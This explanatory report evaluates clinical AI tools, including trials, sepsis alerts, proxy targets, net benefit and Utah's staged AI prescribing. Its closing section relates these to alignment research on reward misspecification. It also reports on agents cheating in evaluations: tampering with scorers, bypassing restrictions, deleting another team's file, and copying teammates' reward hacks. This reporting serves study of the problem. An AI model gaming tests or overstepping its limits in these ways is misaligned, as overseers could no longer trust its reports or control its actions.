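Across two studies of AI Consult at Penda Health in Kenya, clinicians made fewer errors with the tool, but patients did not clearly do better. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from 5,666 of 39,849 visits. The results imply that they found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

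Yet treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the later randomized trial by Agweyu and colleagues. So most of what the raters counted as errors must have done no visible harm within two weeks, presumably because many common illnesses get better anyway. If the tool reduced treatment failures by 13%, as it did treatment errors, it would have prevented about 12 failures among the 4,693 patients in the trial's AI group, but the researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate. Their estimate of the tool's effect ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

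The error ratings have weaknesses too. Raters saw only the written record, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so part of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only somewhat better than chance on whether it contained an error. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

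The randomized trial may also have understated what the tool can do. It began four days after the earlier study ended, in many of the same clinics, so some clinicians in the comparison group had probably used AI Consult before and may have remembered what they learned from it. Clinicians also often did not fully follow good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the most serious alerts and considered 92% of them safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 19.5% and partly followed another 57.3%.

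Spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower per patient with the tool, while running the language model cost about $0.04. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and it excludes the cost of building and maintaining the software.

### Results on simulated cases

Current AI systems are much stronger than the one in the Kenyan trial. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study of the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, published that month in *Science*. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before giving a diagnosis. Microsoft AI reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the company reports 80% for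 the system and 47% for the physicians.

This is good evidence of diagnostic skill, because the system had to decide what to ask and which tests to order, which is harder than answering from a complete summary. The emergency result is more relevant to most hospitals, and its gap of 33 percentage points is still large.

A simulated patient provides information whenever asked, but a real one may forget a symptom, wait hours for a scan or go home before the result arrives. A hospital doctor can also call a specialist, and would normally use the system as an adviser rather than compete with it. The study compares the system with physicians, so it doesn't show how often physicians would accept the system's correct answers or follow its wrong ones.

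Suppose the emergency gap carried over to real patients, so that the system could correct the diagnosis for 33 of every 100. If doctors accept half of these corrections, about 16 patients get the right diagnosis. If that changes treatment for half of them, and the new treatment prevents serious harm in a quarter of those cases, about two patients in 100 benefit. That would be valuable to an emergency department, but the 33 comes from simulated cases and the other three figures are guesses. Measuring them would require a study of real patients.

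### What the successful tools share

The tools with the best results predict something close to what the hospital cares about, and a particular person has a clear next step to take. Their developers also put a lot of work into getting staff to use them. The table compares these features with the results, treating COMPOSER's two hospitals separately.

| Tool | Target | Next step | Who takes it | Rollout | Result for patients |
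|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREWS | Sepsis | Confirm and treat | Doctor or other clinician | Nurses and doctors helped design it | Fewer deaths after quick confirmation |
| COMPOSER, "safety net" hospital | Sepsis within four hours | Notify a doctor | Nurse | Surveys, training and feedback | Fewer deaths than forecast |
| COMPOSER, specialist hospital | Sepsis within four hours | Notify a doctor | Nurse | Surveys, training and feedback | No significant change in deaths |
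| Swedish mammography AI | Breast cancer | Read the mammogram | One or two radiologists | Built into routine screening | More cancers found, effect on deaths unknown |
| AI Consult, randomized trial | Many kinds of clinical error | Review the advice | Clinical officer | No added incentives | No clear change |

The two hospitals in the COMPOSER study had the same model, alert and training, and staff at both completed more sepsis bundles. Deaths fell significantly below the forecast only at the "safety net" hospital, which serves many disadvantaged patients and where care may have had more room to improve. The difference could also be due to chance, since each hospital had only some of the 1,152 patients. Either way, the four features did not guarantee fewer deaths.

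A randomized trial in Thailand supports the same conclusion. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review, reports that 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour when staff had a machine learning alert, compared with about 60% under usual care. The alert had a sound target and a clear next step, and it changed treatment. But the review reports significant benefits to patients in only two of its three outcome studies, apparently those of TREWS and COMPOSER. The warfarin alert that Strom and Schinnar tested also called for a precise action by a specific person, yet it delayed necessary treatment for four patients.

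The best evidence for active rollout comes from Korom and colleagues. In the first month, clinicians with AI Consult made 4.3% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it, a difference that could be due to chance, and they often ignored its most serious warnings. Penda then appointed a respected clinician at each clinic to coach the others, and showed all the clinicians with the tool how their responses to warnings compared with their peers'. In the following weeks, clinicians with the tool made 12.7% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Their share of visits that ended with an unresolved serious warning fell to 20%, but the comparison group's stayed at 40%. In that group, the software recorded warnings without displaying them.

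Besides coaching clinicians, Penda had fixed software delays that made advice arrive too late. The estimates of the reduction in treatment errors before and after coaching are imprecise enough to overlap, and the reduction in errors about which tests to order was slightly smaller after coaching. Clinicians could also have cleared some warnings by adding words to their notes. Still, physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a serious treatment warning and in 34% of those that ended with none, so the warnings reflected more than how clinicians wrote their notes.

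A rollout this thorough makes it hard to tell how much the model itself contributes. COMPOSER's launch followed six months of preparation, including staff education, and a silent trial in which doctors reviewed the model's output. Training nurses to look for sepsis might have helped without any software, and researchers raised the same possibility about the nurses' phone calls at Duke. To separate the two effects, a study would need some departments that received the training but not the model.

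*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* credits much of TREWS's success to the nurses and doctors who helped design it. This is plausible but untested, because nobody compared TREWS with a version built without them. Lists of features that successful tools share also depend on which projects people write about. *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, a commentary on the COMPOSER study, notes that few medical AI models reach randomized trials and that fewer still show meaningful benefits. Teams whose tools failed may have trained their staff just as carefully but never published what they did.

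The features in the table also leave out how much care could improve. In a department where 95 of 100 patients with sepsis already get antibiotics promptly, even a perfect alert can speed up treatment for only five. If only 60 do, it could help up to 40, provided that faster treatment would improve their outcomes.

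## Stating the intended goal and testing a tool against it

A hospital can measure its room for improvement only after someone has said what a tool should improve. Developers usually state a clinical goal at the start of their papers, but some then knowingly build a tool that can't serve it.

For *Burying the Lead*, Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues (2025) searched two research databases for papers from January 2023 to June 2024 about decision support that learns from the free text of health records, such as notes and letters. Ten papers described how a team had developed a model. In three of them, the target variable could not support the main clinical goal. All three teams discussed the problem in their papers and carried on.

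### How a back pain tool lost its goal

Fudickar and colleagues (2024) wanted to send each patient with lower back pain to the treatment that would help most. Their data included questionnaires, health records and the treatment clinicians had referred each patient to, but not whether the patient got better, so they trained a model to predict the referral.

A model that predicted referrals perfectly would send every patient where clinicians already send them. It might save time. It might also help a clinic with worse clinicians make the referrals that good clinicians would, but no one can tell from these data which clinicians were good.

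The team's second goal was to find out whether adding text from the records made predictions more accurate. Almost any target works for that comparison, as long as both models share it. Kernahan and colleagues point out the hidden assumption that the gain would remain once somebody had data on the best treatment. It might not, because a referral letter can reveal what the referring doctor wants, which helps predict the referral but not the patient's recovery. The paper's abstract nonetheless concludes that the extra data make models more accurate in "suggesting optimal treatments for individual patients".

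The other two teams fell back on efficiency as a goal. One wanted to sort referrals to ear, nose and throat specialists by a hospital's official criteria, but trained its model on past decisions that often violated those criteria, because relabeling the records would have taken too long. The other wanted to find depression that cancer doctors were missing, but trained its model on cases that doctors had diagnosed. Both models could still make a process faster, if not better. All three papers also added something new to the research literature, which is a researcher's goal rather than a patient's.

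In fairness to these teams, researchers need to publish attempts that fall short so that others can learn from them, and Kernahan and colleagues agree. A faster process also has some value. But none of the papers addressed whether the speed was worth having without better quality. If staff have to check every output, the tool may save little time. This defense is weakest for the abstracts, since a hospital manager who read only the one on back pain would think the tool picks the best treatment.

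Three out of ten is a poor guide to how common the problem is. Even if the ten papers were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The papers also described research projects that used free text, not products that hospitals had bought. The reviewers had no access to the data and relied on what each team disclosed, so they would have missed a wrong target that a team never noticed or never mentioned.

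### Writing down the ideal target first

The review's method does not require access to the model. The reader first writes down the clinical goal and how the tool is supposed to help meet it. The reader then defines the ideal target by specifying exactly what the model would have to predict and who or what should supply the labels, such as a specialist, a laboratory test or a general practitioner. Finally, the reader compares this target with the one the developers used.

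Kernahan and colleagues did this with finished papers, but a hospital can do it before it builds or buys a tool. The table extends their method to a made-up sepsis alert.

| What to write down | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision | Which waiting patients a doctor should see next |
| Action | A nurse phones the doctor, who examines the patient and may start treatment |
| Who benefits | Septic patients whom staff would otherwise have treated later |
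| Ideal target | Sepsis that staff have not noticed, in a patient whom earlier treatment would help |
| Actual target | Meeting the Sepsis-3 definition within four hours |
| What the actual target omits | Septic patients without a culture order; whether staff already suspect sepsis; whether earlier treatment would help |
| People to ask | Nurses, emergency doctors, former sepsis patients and their families |
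| Result that would end use | After 2,000 alerts, fewer than one in ten has led to treatment the doctor had not already planned |

Each omission suggests a check. Doctors could estimate how many septic patients the label misses by reading a random 300 charts of patients for whom nobody ordered a culture. If three of those patients had sepsis, that 1% rate would mean about 200 missed cases among 20,000 such patients. With 600 cases on record, the label would be missing a quarter of the total. But with only three cases found, the true number missed could be anywhere from about 40 to 580. A precise answer would take thousands of charts, and reading them would be most of the work in this method, which otherwise takes a few meetings.

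Asking the people affected can change the target. Patients with back pain may care more about returning to work than about a pain score, and developers can't learn that from the records.

The last row matters because, without a definition of success and failure, developers can go on redesigning a tool that will never serve its goal. Kernahan and colleagues therefore recommend setting that definition before work starts. Doing so also prevents disputes over how to measure benefit. Estimates of the lives saved by the COMPOSER sepsis model ranged from about nine to 22 depending on the comparison, and a hospital that had chosen its comparison beforehand would have had a single estimate.

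The procedure is an inexpensive way to catch a wrong target before anyone has paid for a tool. It doesn't catch a hidden aim, as the contract for the opioid alert showed, and it depends on people who know how the data were produced. The evidence for it is mostly retrospective. The review found three bad targets from the papers alone but did not test whether teams that write down an ideal target build better tools.

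*proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes software from the technology company Meta that formally compares a proxy with the real outcome, using past data where both are available. It tests whether the sample represents the population, whether the proxy tracks the outcome for individuals, whether the two lead to the same overall conclusion, and whether their relationship holds in other settings. A proxy can pass one test and fail another. For example, it can be noisy for individuals but still give a sound average, or be accurate for most people but misleading about a particular group.

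Darmon and colleagues detail six uses of the method at Meta. Two ended with the rejection of every candidate proxy, and one of those rejections stopped the company from using a model trained on biased outcomes. Such a check can therefore end a project, which the three medical teams' own doubts did not do. However, none of the six uses was clinical, and the method needs cases in which someone has measured the real outcome. Nobody had such cases for the best treatment of back pain.

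### How many false alarms one true case is worth

Even with a good target, a hospital needs a way to weigh true alerts against false ones. Net benefit does this with one number:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of true alerts, FP the number of false ones and n the number of patients. The term p is the lowest risk at which acting is worthwhile. A doctor who would examine a patient for a 10% chance of sepsis, but not for less, has a p of 10%. Among ten patients at that risk, one has sepsis and nine don't, so this doctor accepts nine unnecessary examinations to find one case. The fraction p/(1 − p) is then 1/9, so each false alert cancels a ninth of a true one.

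The tool from the first section, with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity, produced 18 true alerts and 97 false ones among 1,000 patients. Raising its threshold reduced these to 15 true alerts and about 49 false ones.

| | p = 10% (nine false alarms accepted per true case) | p = 20% (four accepted) |
|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | +0.007 | −0.006 |
| Higher threshold | +0.010 | +0.003 |
| Alert for every patient | −0.08 | −0.21 |
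| No alerts | 0 | 0 |

A net benefit of +0.007 is equivalent to finding seven sick patients per 1,000 without any false alarms. At the original threshold, the tool produces about 5.4 false alerts for each true one, so it helps only hospitals that would accept more than that. The same alerts therefore help a hospital that accepts nine false alarms per true case and harm one that accepts four. The higher threshold gives both hospitals a greater net benefit. The original, lower threshold is better only for a hospital that would accept at least 16 extra false alarms to find one more patient.

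The last two rows show the results of working without a tool, which a useful tool should beat. *LeakBench* (2026), a test for AI agents that build clinical models, makes the same comparison and cites Vickers and Elkin (2006) for it. Examining everyone can be the best policy when an examination is a small burden and a missed case does great harm. In this example, it is best if the hospital would accept more than about 73 false alarms to find one true case.

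Net benefit shows when a tool's alerts aren't worth the interruption despite a respectable AUROC. It is easy to calculate, but agreeing on the threshold p is harder, because a nurse who answers the alerts and a patient who might have sepsis may choose very different values. A hospital should therefore calculate net benefit for a range of values and see whether the decision changes.

The formula doesn't measure whether acting on an alert does any good. It gives full credit for an alert about a patient whom staff were already treating, counts all true cases as equally worth finding, and assumes the recorded label is correct. The arithmetic is sound, but showing that the formula leads to better choices would require comparing hospitals that used it with hospitals that didn't.

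### Labels for a model's values

A hospital can write down its p and debate it, but a language model's advice contains similar judgments about risk, cost and patients' wishes without stating them as a number. University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* describes a proposal to disclose these judgments, made in a paper led by Isaac Kohane of Harvard. Each clinical AI system would carry a "Values In the Model" label, similar to the nutrition label on food.

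The proposal gives the example of a 60-year-old man with back pain. A system shaped by a hospital that is paid for each service recommends an MRI scan, while one tuned by an insurer recommends physical therapy and waiting, and doctors could defend either choice. The proposed label would show how a system responds to a standard set of cases that put values in conflict, and how its choices compare with those of patients, clinicians and insurers. Developers would also disclose whether they had tuned the system towards a particular viewpoint.

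Two studies show what might go on such a label. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, wrote 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable recommendations. In one, a doctor must decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against the patient's will. For each option, they recorded whether it promotes (+1), violates (−1) or leaves alone (0) each of four values: autonomy, acting in the patient's interest, avoiding harm, and justice. They then fitted this equation to the choices of 12 language models and 25 physicians:

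log-odds of choosing option 1 = Σ w × (score of option 1 − score of option 2)

The sum runs over the four values, and w is the weight for each value that best explains the choices. If a model keeps choosing the option that respects the patient's wishes, whatever else is at stake, its weight for autonomy will be high. The method is based on choices because models, like doctors, don't always act on the values they profess.

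Most of the models had priorities within the range of the physicians', but each model was more consistent than the physicians were as a group. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option, but a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases. Patients who see different doctors get varied advice on such questions. If every clinic in a region used the same model, nearly all patients would get the same advice on questions that doctors have not settled.

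Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested whether models adjust their recommendations to the patient's values. Basu gave four models a cancer case and a cardiology case, with statements of what the patient preferred, such as quality of life over length of life. When no preference was stated, GPT-5.2 rated its own recommendations 3.5 on a scale of aggressiveness from 1 to 5, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro rated theirs 2.0. All four models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average, and not always in the direction the patient would want.

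The acknowledgment is worrying because a doctor who reads that the model has considered the patient's wishes may not check whether the advice changed. But the evidence is thin. Two cases are too few to characterize a model, the ratings came from the models themselves, and some of the patient statements, such as a wish to take part in decisions, gave no clear reason to treat more or less aggressively. Asking GPT-5.2 to report its own values before answering raised the number of shifts in the right direction from four to five out of eight.

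A label could reveal a built-in preference that no accuracy test would find. It would take a lot of work to maintain, since Basu found that one model's leanings differed between cardiology and cancer, and developers have already replaced the models in both studies. The measurements are also rough. Chandak and colleagues found that pairs of physicians who rescored the options in the 50 dilemmas agreed only 59% of the time, mostly because one saw a value at stake where the other saw none. Both studies measured only models, so neither shows that a doctor who reads a label makes a different decision.

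### Does the model only repeat what clinicians know?

A tool can have an acceptable target and still add nothing if its accuracy comes from what staff have already noticed. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of about 42.9 million hospitalizations. Models that used only administrative data and records of what the care team did, with no laboratory results or vital signs, performed nearly as well as published models that used the full health record.

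They want developers to answer two questions before a hospital uses a tool: whether the information that makes it accurate exists when staff most need help, and whether anyone has tested it where that information is different, for example at a hospital where doctors order tests differently. Ordinary checks for leakage don't settle either question, because a doctor's order may legitimately be in the record when the model makes its prediction.

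They propose testing a tool that should work before clinicians suspect anything by counting only the predictions it made before a visible sign of suspicion. Kamran and colleagues applied much the same cutoff to Epic's first sepsis model. The evaluator chooses the sign in advance and then repeats the analysis with other signs.

A stronger claim is that the model detected a change in the patient before the staff did. Yang and colleagues propose three tests of this claim. First, doctors read records cut off at set times, without knowing what happened next, and judge whether the patient has departed from the expected recovery. Second, the evaluator compares the model's scores with those judgments and counts the false alarms. Third, the evaluator compares when the alert fired with when the patient's own doctors first showed signs of suspecting a problem.

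For example, a patient is recovering from surgery on the pancreas. The reviewers see nothing unusual in the record up to 6:00 am, but they see a problem in the record up to noon. The doctor orders a scan at 6:00 pm.

| Time of the alert | What it means |
|---|---|
| 5:00 am | A forecast, made before there was a visible change to notice |
| 9:00 am | Unclear, because the change became visible at some point between 6:00 am and noon |
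| 2:00 pm | The model flagged a visible change four hours before the doctor acted |
| 7:00 pm | Too late to add anything to the doctor's suspicion |

If the hospital recorded the complication only the next morning, a conventional evaluation would count all four alerts as early.

The tests would expose a model that copies its users. They can't detect a doctor's unspoken worry, though, so an alert that comes before the scan order may still come after the doctor's first suspicion. Having several doctors read partial records is expensive, so Yang and colleagues suggest doing it for a sample. Yang and colleagues analyzed no data of their own, and the full sequence of tests is untried, although the simpler cutoff has already proved useful on Epic's models. Passing the tests would also not show that patients benefit, and a model that fails could still help them, since even late alerts can be useful.

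### Running a tool silently

The timing test works only while staff can't see the alerts, because an alert could prompt the order that marks the doctor's suspicion. This is one reason for silent evaluation, which means running the model on live patients without showing clinicians its output. Silent evaluation also tests things that old records can't, such as whether laboratory results reach the model in time and how many alerts a nurse would face in a shift.

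The evaluation has to run long enough to include enough patients with the condition to estimate sensitivity precisely. In the 1,000-patient example, only 30 have the condition, so an observed sensitivity of 60% could reflect a true sensitivity anywhere from about 42% to 78%. To estimate it to within five percentage points, the hospital would need roughly 12,000 patients. A large emergency department sees that many in a couple of months, while a small one might need a year.

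Some clinicians will object that the model may be right about a patient whom staff are about to miss. The objection is serious if the tool works, but the hospital is still testing whether it does. The ethics board in Philadelphia had the same worry about the warfarin alert, which later delayed treatment for four patients. One compromise is to have a doctor outside the care team check the most extreme scores each day, though this takes staff time and slightly weakens the test.

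Silent evaluation has often corrected vendors' accounts of how their products perform. The silent study at three Boston-area hospitals found about 24 false alerts for each true one when it counted every prediction. But silent evaluation can't show what staff will do. If an alert appears only when a social worker opens the patient's chart, and social workers open 60% of charts, then a model that identifies 50% of the patients in the silent phase may alert staff to only 30% in use.

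Reviewing a sample of overrides after launch fills part of that gap. The review requires few resources to start and has exposed faults such as the error in Vanderbilt's insulin alert. But its results depend on the reviewer's standards, and it misses both wrong advice that clinicians followed and alerts that should have appeared but didn't.

### Staged release in Utah

A silent phase ends with a decision to show the tool's output to everyone or to no one. Staged release makes that decision gradually, loosening human review as results come in. Utah is trying staged release with AI systems that prescribe medication, under agreements that suspend some of the state's rules for a year.

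The newest program, which Nolla Health announced in October, uses AI to issue first prescriptions for acne from a short list of topical treatments (ABC News, *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah*, 2026). It has three stages of physician review (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). Two earlier programs only renew prescriptions. Legion renews psychiatric drugs under rules set out by the Utah Department of Commerce, and Doctronic renews nearly 200 common drugs, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore.

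| Program | Before the prescription goes out | Reviewed afterwards | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla, new acne prescriptions | First 100 patients | Up to the 500th patient | Weekly sample |
| Legion, psychiatric renewals | First 250 requests, with over 98% agreement | Next 1,000, with over 99% agreement | Monthly random sample |
| Doctronic, general renewals | First 250 renewals in each class of drug | – | Random sample of about 10% |

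Legion's pass marks are a rare public example of setting the required result before a test. They allow at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. If physicians disagreed with 3% of the AI's decisions in the long run, the AI would still have about a one in eight chance of passing the first stage by luck. It would have almost no chance of passing the second, where about 30 disagreements would be expected. The second stage is more likely to catch this problem because it is longer, but by then patients are already receiving the drugs.

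Rare harm is harder to catch. If one Nolla patient in 100 had a serious problem that a physician could spot, there would be a 63% chance of finding at least one case in the first 100 patients. For a problem affecting one in 1,000, the chance is about 10%, rising to only 39% by the 500th patient. Checking a 10% sample after that would catch, on average, one such case per 10,000 prescriptions. These odds are tolerable for a skin cream but not for a blood thinner, so the short list of drugs probably protects patients more than the stages do.

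At five minutes a patient, reviewing 500 patients takes about 42 hours of a physician's time, which is little by medical standards. The state adds some protection. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) says that the permission is not an endorsement, and it forbids Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm that its AI's output causes. The permission lasts twelve months from launch, so someone will have to argue for extending it, whereas most hospital alerts stay on by default.

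However, agreement with a physician is only a proxy for a correct decision. If the AI and the physician make the same mistake, the case counts as a success. A physician who sees the AI's choice first may also approve it too readily, as the radiologists did with wrong suggestions about mammograms. Utah could reduce this problem by having physicians decide some cases before they see the AI's answer. Legion must also report complaints and adverse health outcomes every month, which brings the test closer to what patients care about.

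Nolla announced its program only in October 2026, so it is too early to tell whether staged release works. Even a perfect record of agreement would not answer the main question about acne treatment, which is how patients' skin clearance and side effects compare with those of similar patients who saw a doctor.

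## How far the clinical record applies to other AI systems

Utah's rules limit Nolla's AI to a short list of skin treatments. Many companies now give AI agents much more freedom, letting them carry out long tasks such as writing software with little supervision. Some failures in hospitals came from badly stated goals, which can happen with any machine. Others depended on how risk scores or hospitals work.

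AI alignment researchers study how to make AI systems do what people intend. They have their own names for several of the problems seen in clinical decision support, and have done some mathematical work on them.

### Misspecified rewards and Goodhart's law

Developers often train an AI system with a reward function, a rule that scores each action in each situation. Training then favors behavior that earns a high total score. Reward misspecification is a difference between this rule and what the people concerned value. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a system that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game, with the game's points as the reward. The system learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

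The care program's cost model had the same basic fault, since its developers set a target that differed from need. But it was trained to make accurate forecasts, not to take actions. The boat gained points by changing what happened on the course, while the cost model had no way to make its forecast come true by raising a patient's spending.

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become a worse guide once people use it as a target. Medicare's imaging demonstration may be an example, since the ratings improved while the number of scans hardly changed. Filters trained on which alerts clinicians accept carry a similar risk. The cost model fits less well, because equally sick Black and White patients already had different costs before anyone used the score.

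*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) cites an analysis that separates four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. One of them applies directly to risk scores and occurs even when nobody games the score. Suppose a score equals a patient's need plus random error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. Patients who score four points above the mean will then, on average, be only two points above the mean in need, because selecting high scores also selects large positive errors.

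### Treating a stated objective as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a system should treat its reward function as evidence about what the designer wants, not as the final word. The method assumes, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains, that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behavior in the training environment. The system can then work backwards:

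P(true goal | stated goal) ∝ P(stated goal | true goal) × P(true goal)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right is the chance that a designer with a given true goal would have chosen this stated goal. It is high if following the stated goal would have served the true goal well in training.

A developer might build a model to choose patients for a care program at a hospital where everyone gets the care they need. Ranking patients by cost or by illness would select the same people there, so a developer who wanted either could just as well have written "cost" as the model's goal. If the two goals were equally likely before we saw that choice, they remain equally likely afterward. At a second hospital, where some patients struggle to reach a clinic, the two rankings differ. A cautious system would enroll the patients who rank highly on both and refer the others to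 a person.

Inverse reward design would probably have made things worse with the real cost model. Cost and illness already identified different patients in the data, so the choice of cost would have counted as evidence that the designer cared less about illness. But the designer chose cost partly because it was convenient, a reason the method's assumption excludes. The method helps when a sensible objective is used in a new situation, but it offers little protection when the original objective was a bad choice.

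### What a contract leaves out

Economists have studied a similar problem between employers and workers. A complete contract would state the payment for every action in every circumstance. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee every circumstance, drafting costs money, and courts can't verify everything that matters. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI reward functions are incomplete for similar reasons, which makes misspecification "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". On this view, a hospital should plan for flaws in its target instead of searching for a perfect one.

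One result from this literature is that rewarding the easily measured parts of a job can draw effort away from the other parts. A school that pays teachers by test scores, for example, may get more test practice and less creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can work better. SEP-1 poses the same risk, because completed bundles are easier to count than time spent with other patients. This result suggests that Medicare might do better to reward bundles less strongly than it could. The clinical studies don't test this, since none of them compared hospitals under weaker and stronger incentives.

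The comparison is most useful for the terms a contract leaves unwritten. Suppose a worker's contract pays only for moving boxes across a room, and a vase stands in the way. The worker walks around it because law, custom and the risk of losing the job supply an unwritten term about breaking things. A robot given only the written terms would knock it over. At Duke, the specification for Sepsis Watch worked partly because nurses supplied its unwritten terms through the way they prepared and timed their calls.

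The comparison fails on motives because a worker, unlike a risk score, has interests and may bargain or hide information. The conflicts in the clinical record were between people, and in the opioid alert case the written contract helped to conceal what both companies wanted.

### When an objective omits something people value

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a result about objectives that are correct but incomplete. In their model, a person values L features of the world and gives a machine an objective that includes only J of them, where J is smaller than L. More of any feature is always better, but resources are limited, so the machine eventually must give up some of one feature to get more of another.

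Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the objective includes only those two. The table follows the site from a made-up starting point.

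| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| Midway | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The early gains are real, so a company that evaluated the site midway would correctly conclude that the objective had worked so far.

The theorem generalizes the last row. If the process settles down, every feature left out of the objective ends at its minimum. If those minimums are low enough, the person's welfare can fall below any given level, whichever features the objective includes. The theorem requires that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable, which is usual when each extra gain is worth less than the one before. It also requires that the objective never changes and that the machine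 maximizes it.

Hospitals meet the theorem's first requirement, since nurses' time is limited, but not the last, since families and colleagues would soon complain if staff neglected all their other patients to complete sepsis bundles. None of the clinical studies found harm that grew without limit. The theorem is better read as a warning about the harm that such complaints prevent. It also shows a limitation of net benefit, which weighs only the errors that someone thought to include.

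An objective can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for reaching a useful intermediate stage can cause this. Suppose reaching the real goal is worth 100 points but takes another 50 steps each time, an average of about 2 points a step. If the objective also gives 5 points for each step spent at the intermediate stage, the best policy is to stay there forever. The sepsis bundle is an intermediate stage of this kind, but the effect is weaker because a hospital can't keep completing the bundle for the same patient.

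Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. One is to forbid any change to the omitted features, which is hard when nobody has a list of them. The other is to let the person revise the objective as things change. Even that is not enough by itself, because a machine might ruin an omitted feature for a tiny gain before anyone could react. But if it gives up omitted features only as far as its gains require, an objective made of the features that currently matter most, relative to the resources they use, guarantees improvement close to the current state. The person has to step in before the machine leaves that safe region:

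speed of change × time between reviews < size of the safe region

Suppose an objective stays safe for 40 changes. If a system makes 10 changes a month, a review every three months is enough, and a hospital committee can manage that. If the system makes 10 changes an hour, someone has to review it at least every four hours, which is too often for a hospital committee.

### Scores that predict and agents that search

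In hospitals, people search for ways to get a better result, which a risk score can't do for itself. Developers try one model after another until the AUROC improves, and vendors adjust a product until it sells. In Medicare's demonstration, a doctor went back over the diagnosis codes until the software rated the scan appropriate. A model retrained on data it has influenced can drift far from what the hospital wanted, but it does so without searching for loopholes.

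Agents do find loopholes. In December 2026, the safety testing company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rates for the 20 models ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, which looks much like the vase example, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

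The range suggests developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and the newer Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. The estimates are rough (the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%), so small differences between the leading models mean little. The scenarios also give agents a chance to cheat, which everyday tasks may not. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself.

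The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models that worked around restrictions instead of stopping. The cases found so far had minimal real-world impact.

Workarounds also spread between AI agents, as they do between doctors who tell each other which box gets a scan approved. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still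 cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

These results add urgency to the clinical lesson that a workaround can look normal in a log. An agent that cheats to pass a test is logged as passing, just as a copied barcode is logged as a normal scan. Vaid's experiments also suggest that catching the cheat isn't enough while other agents can still read it, so the obvious response is to delete it from the shared record.

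### Goals stated in words

Language models might make much of this easier. A hospital could tell one to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care, without translating that goal into a billing field. A model can also ask when it is unsure what someone wants. And the models have learned from a vast amount of human writing, which reflects many of the unwritten terms that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought a robot would need.

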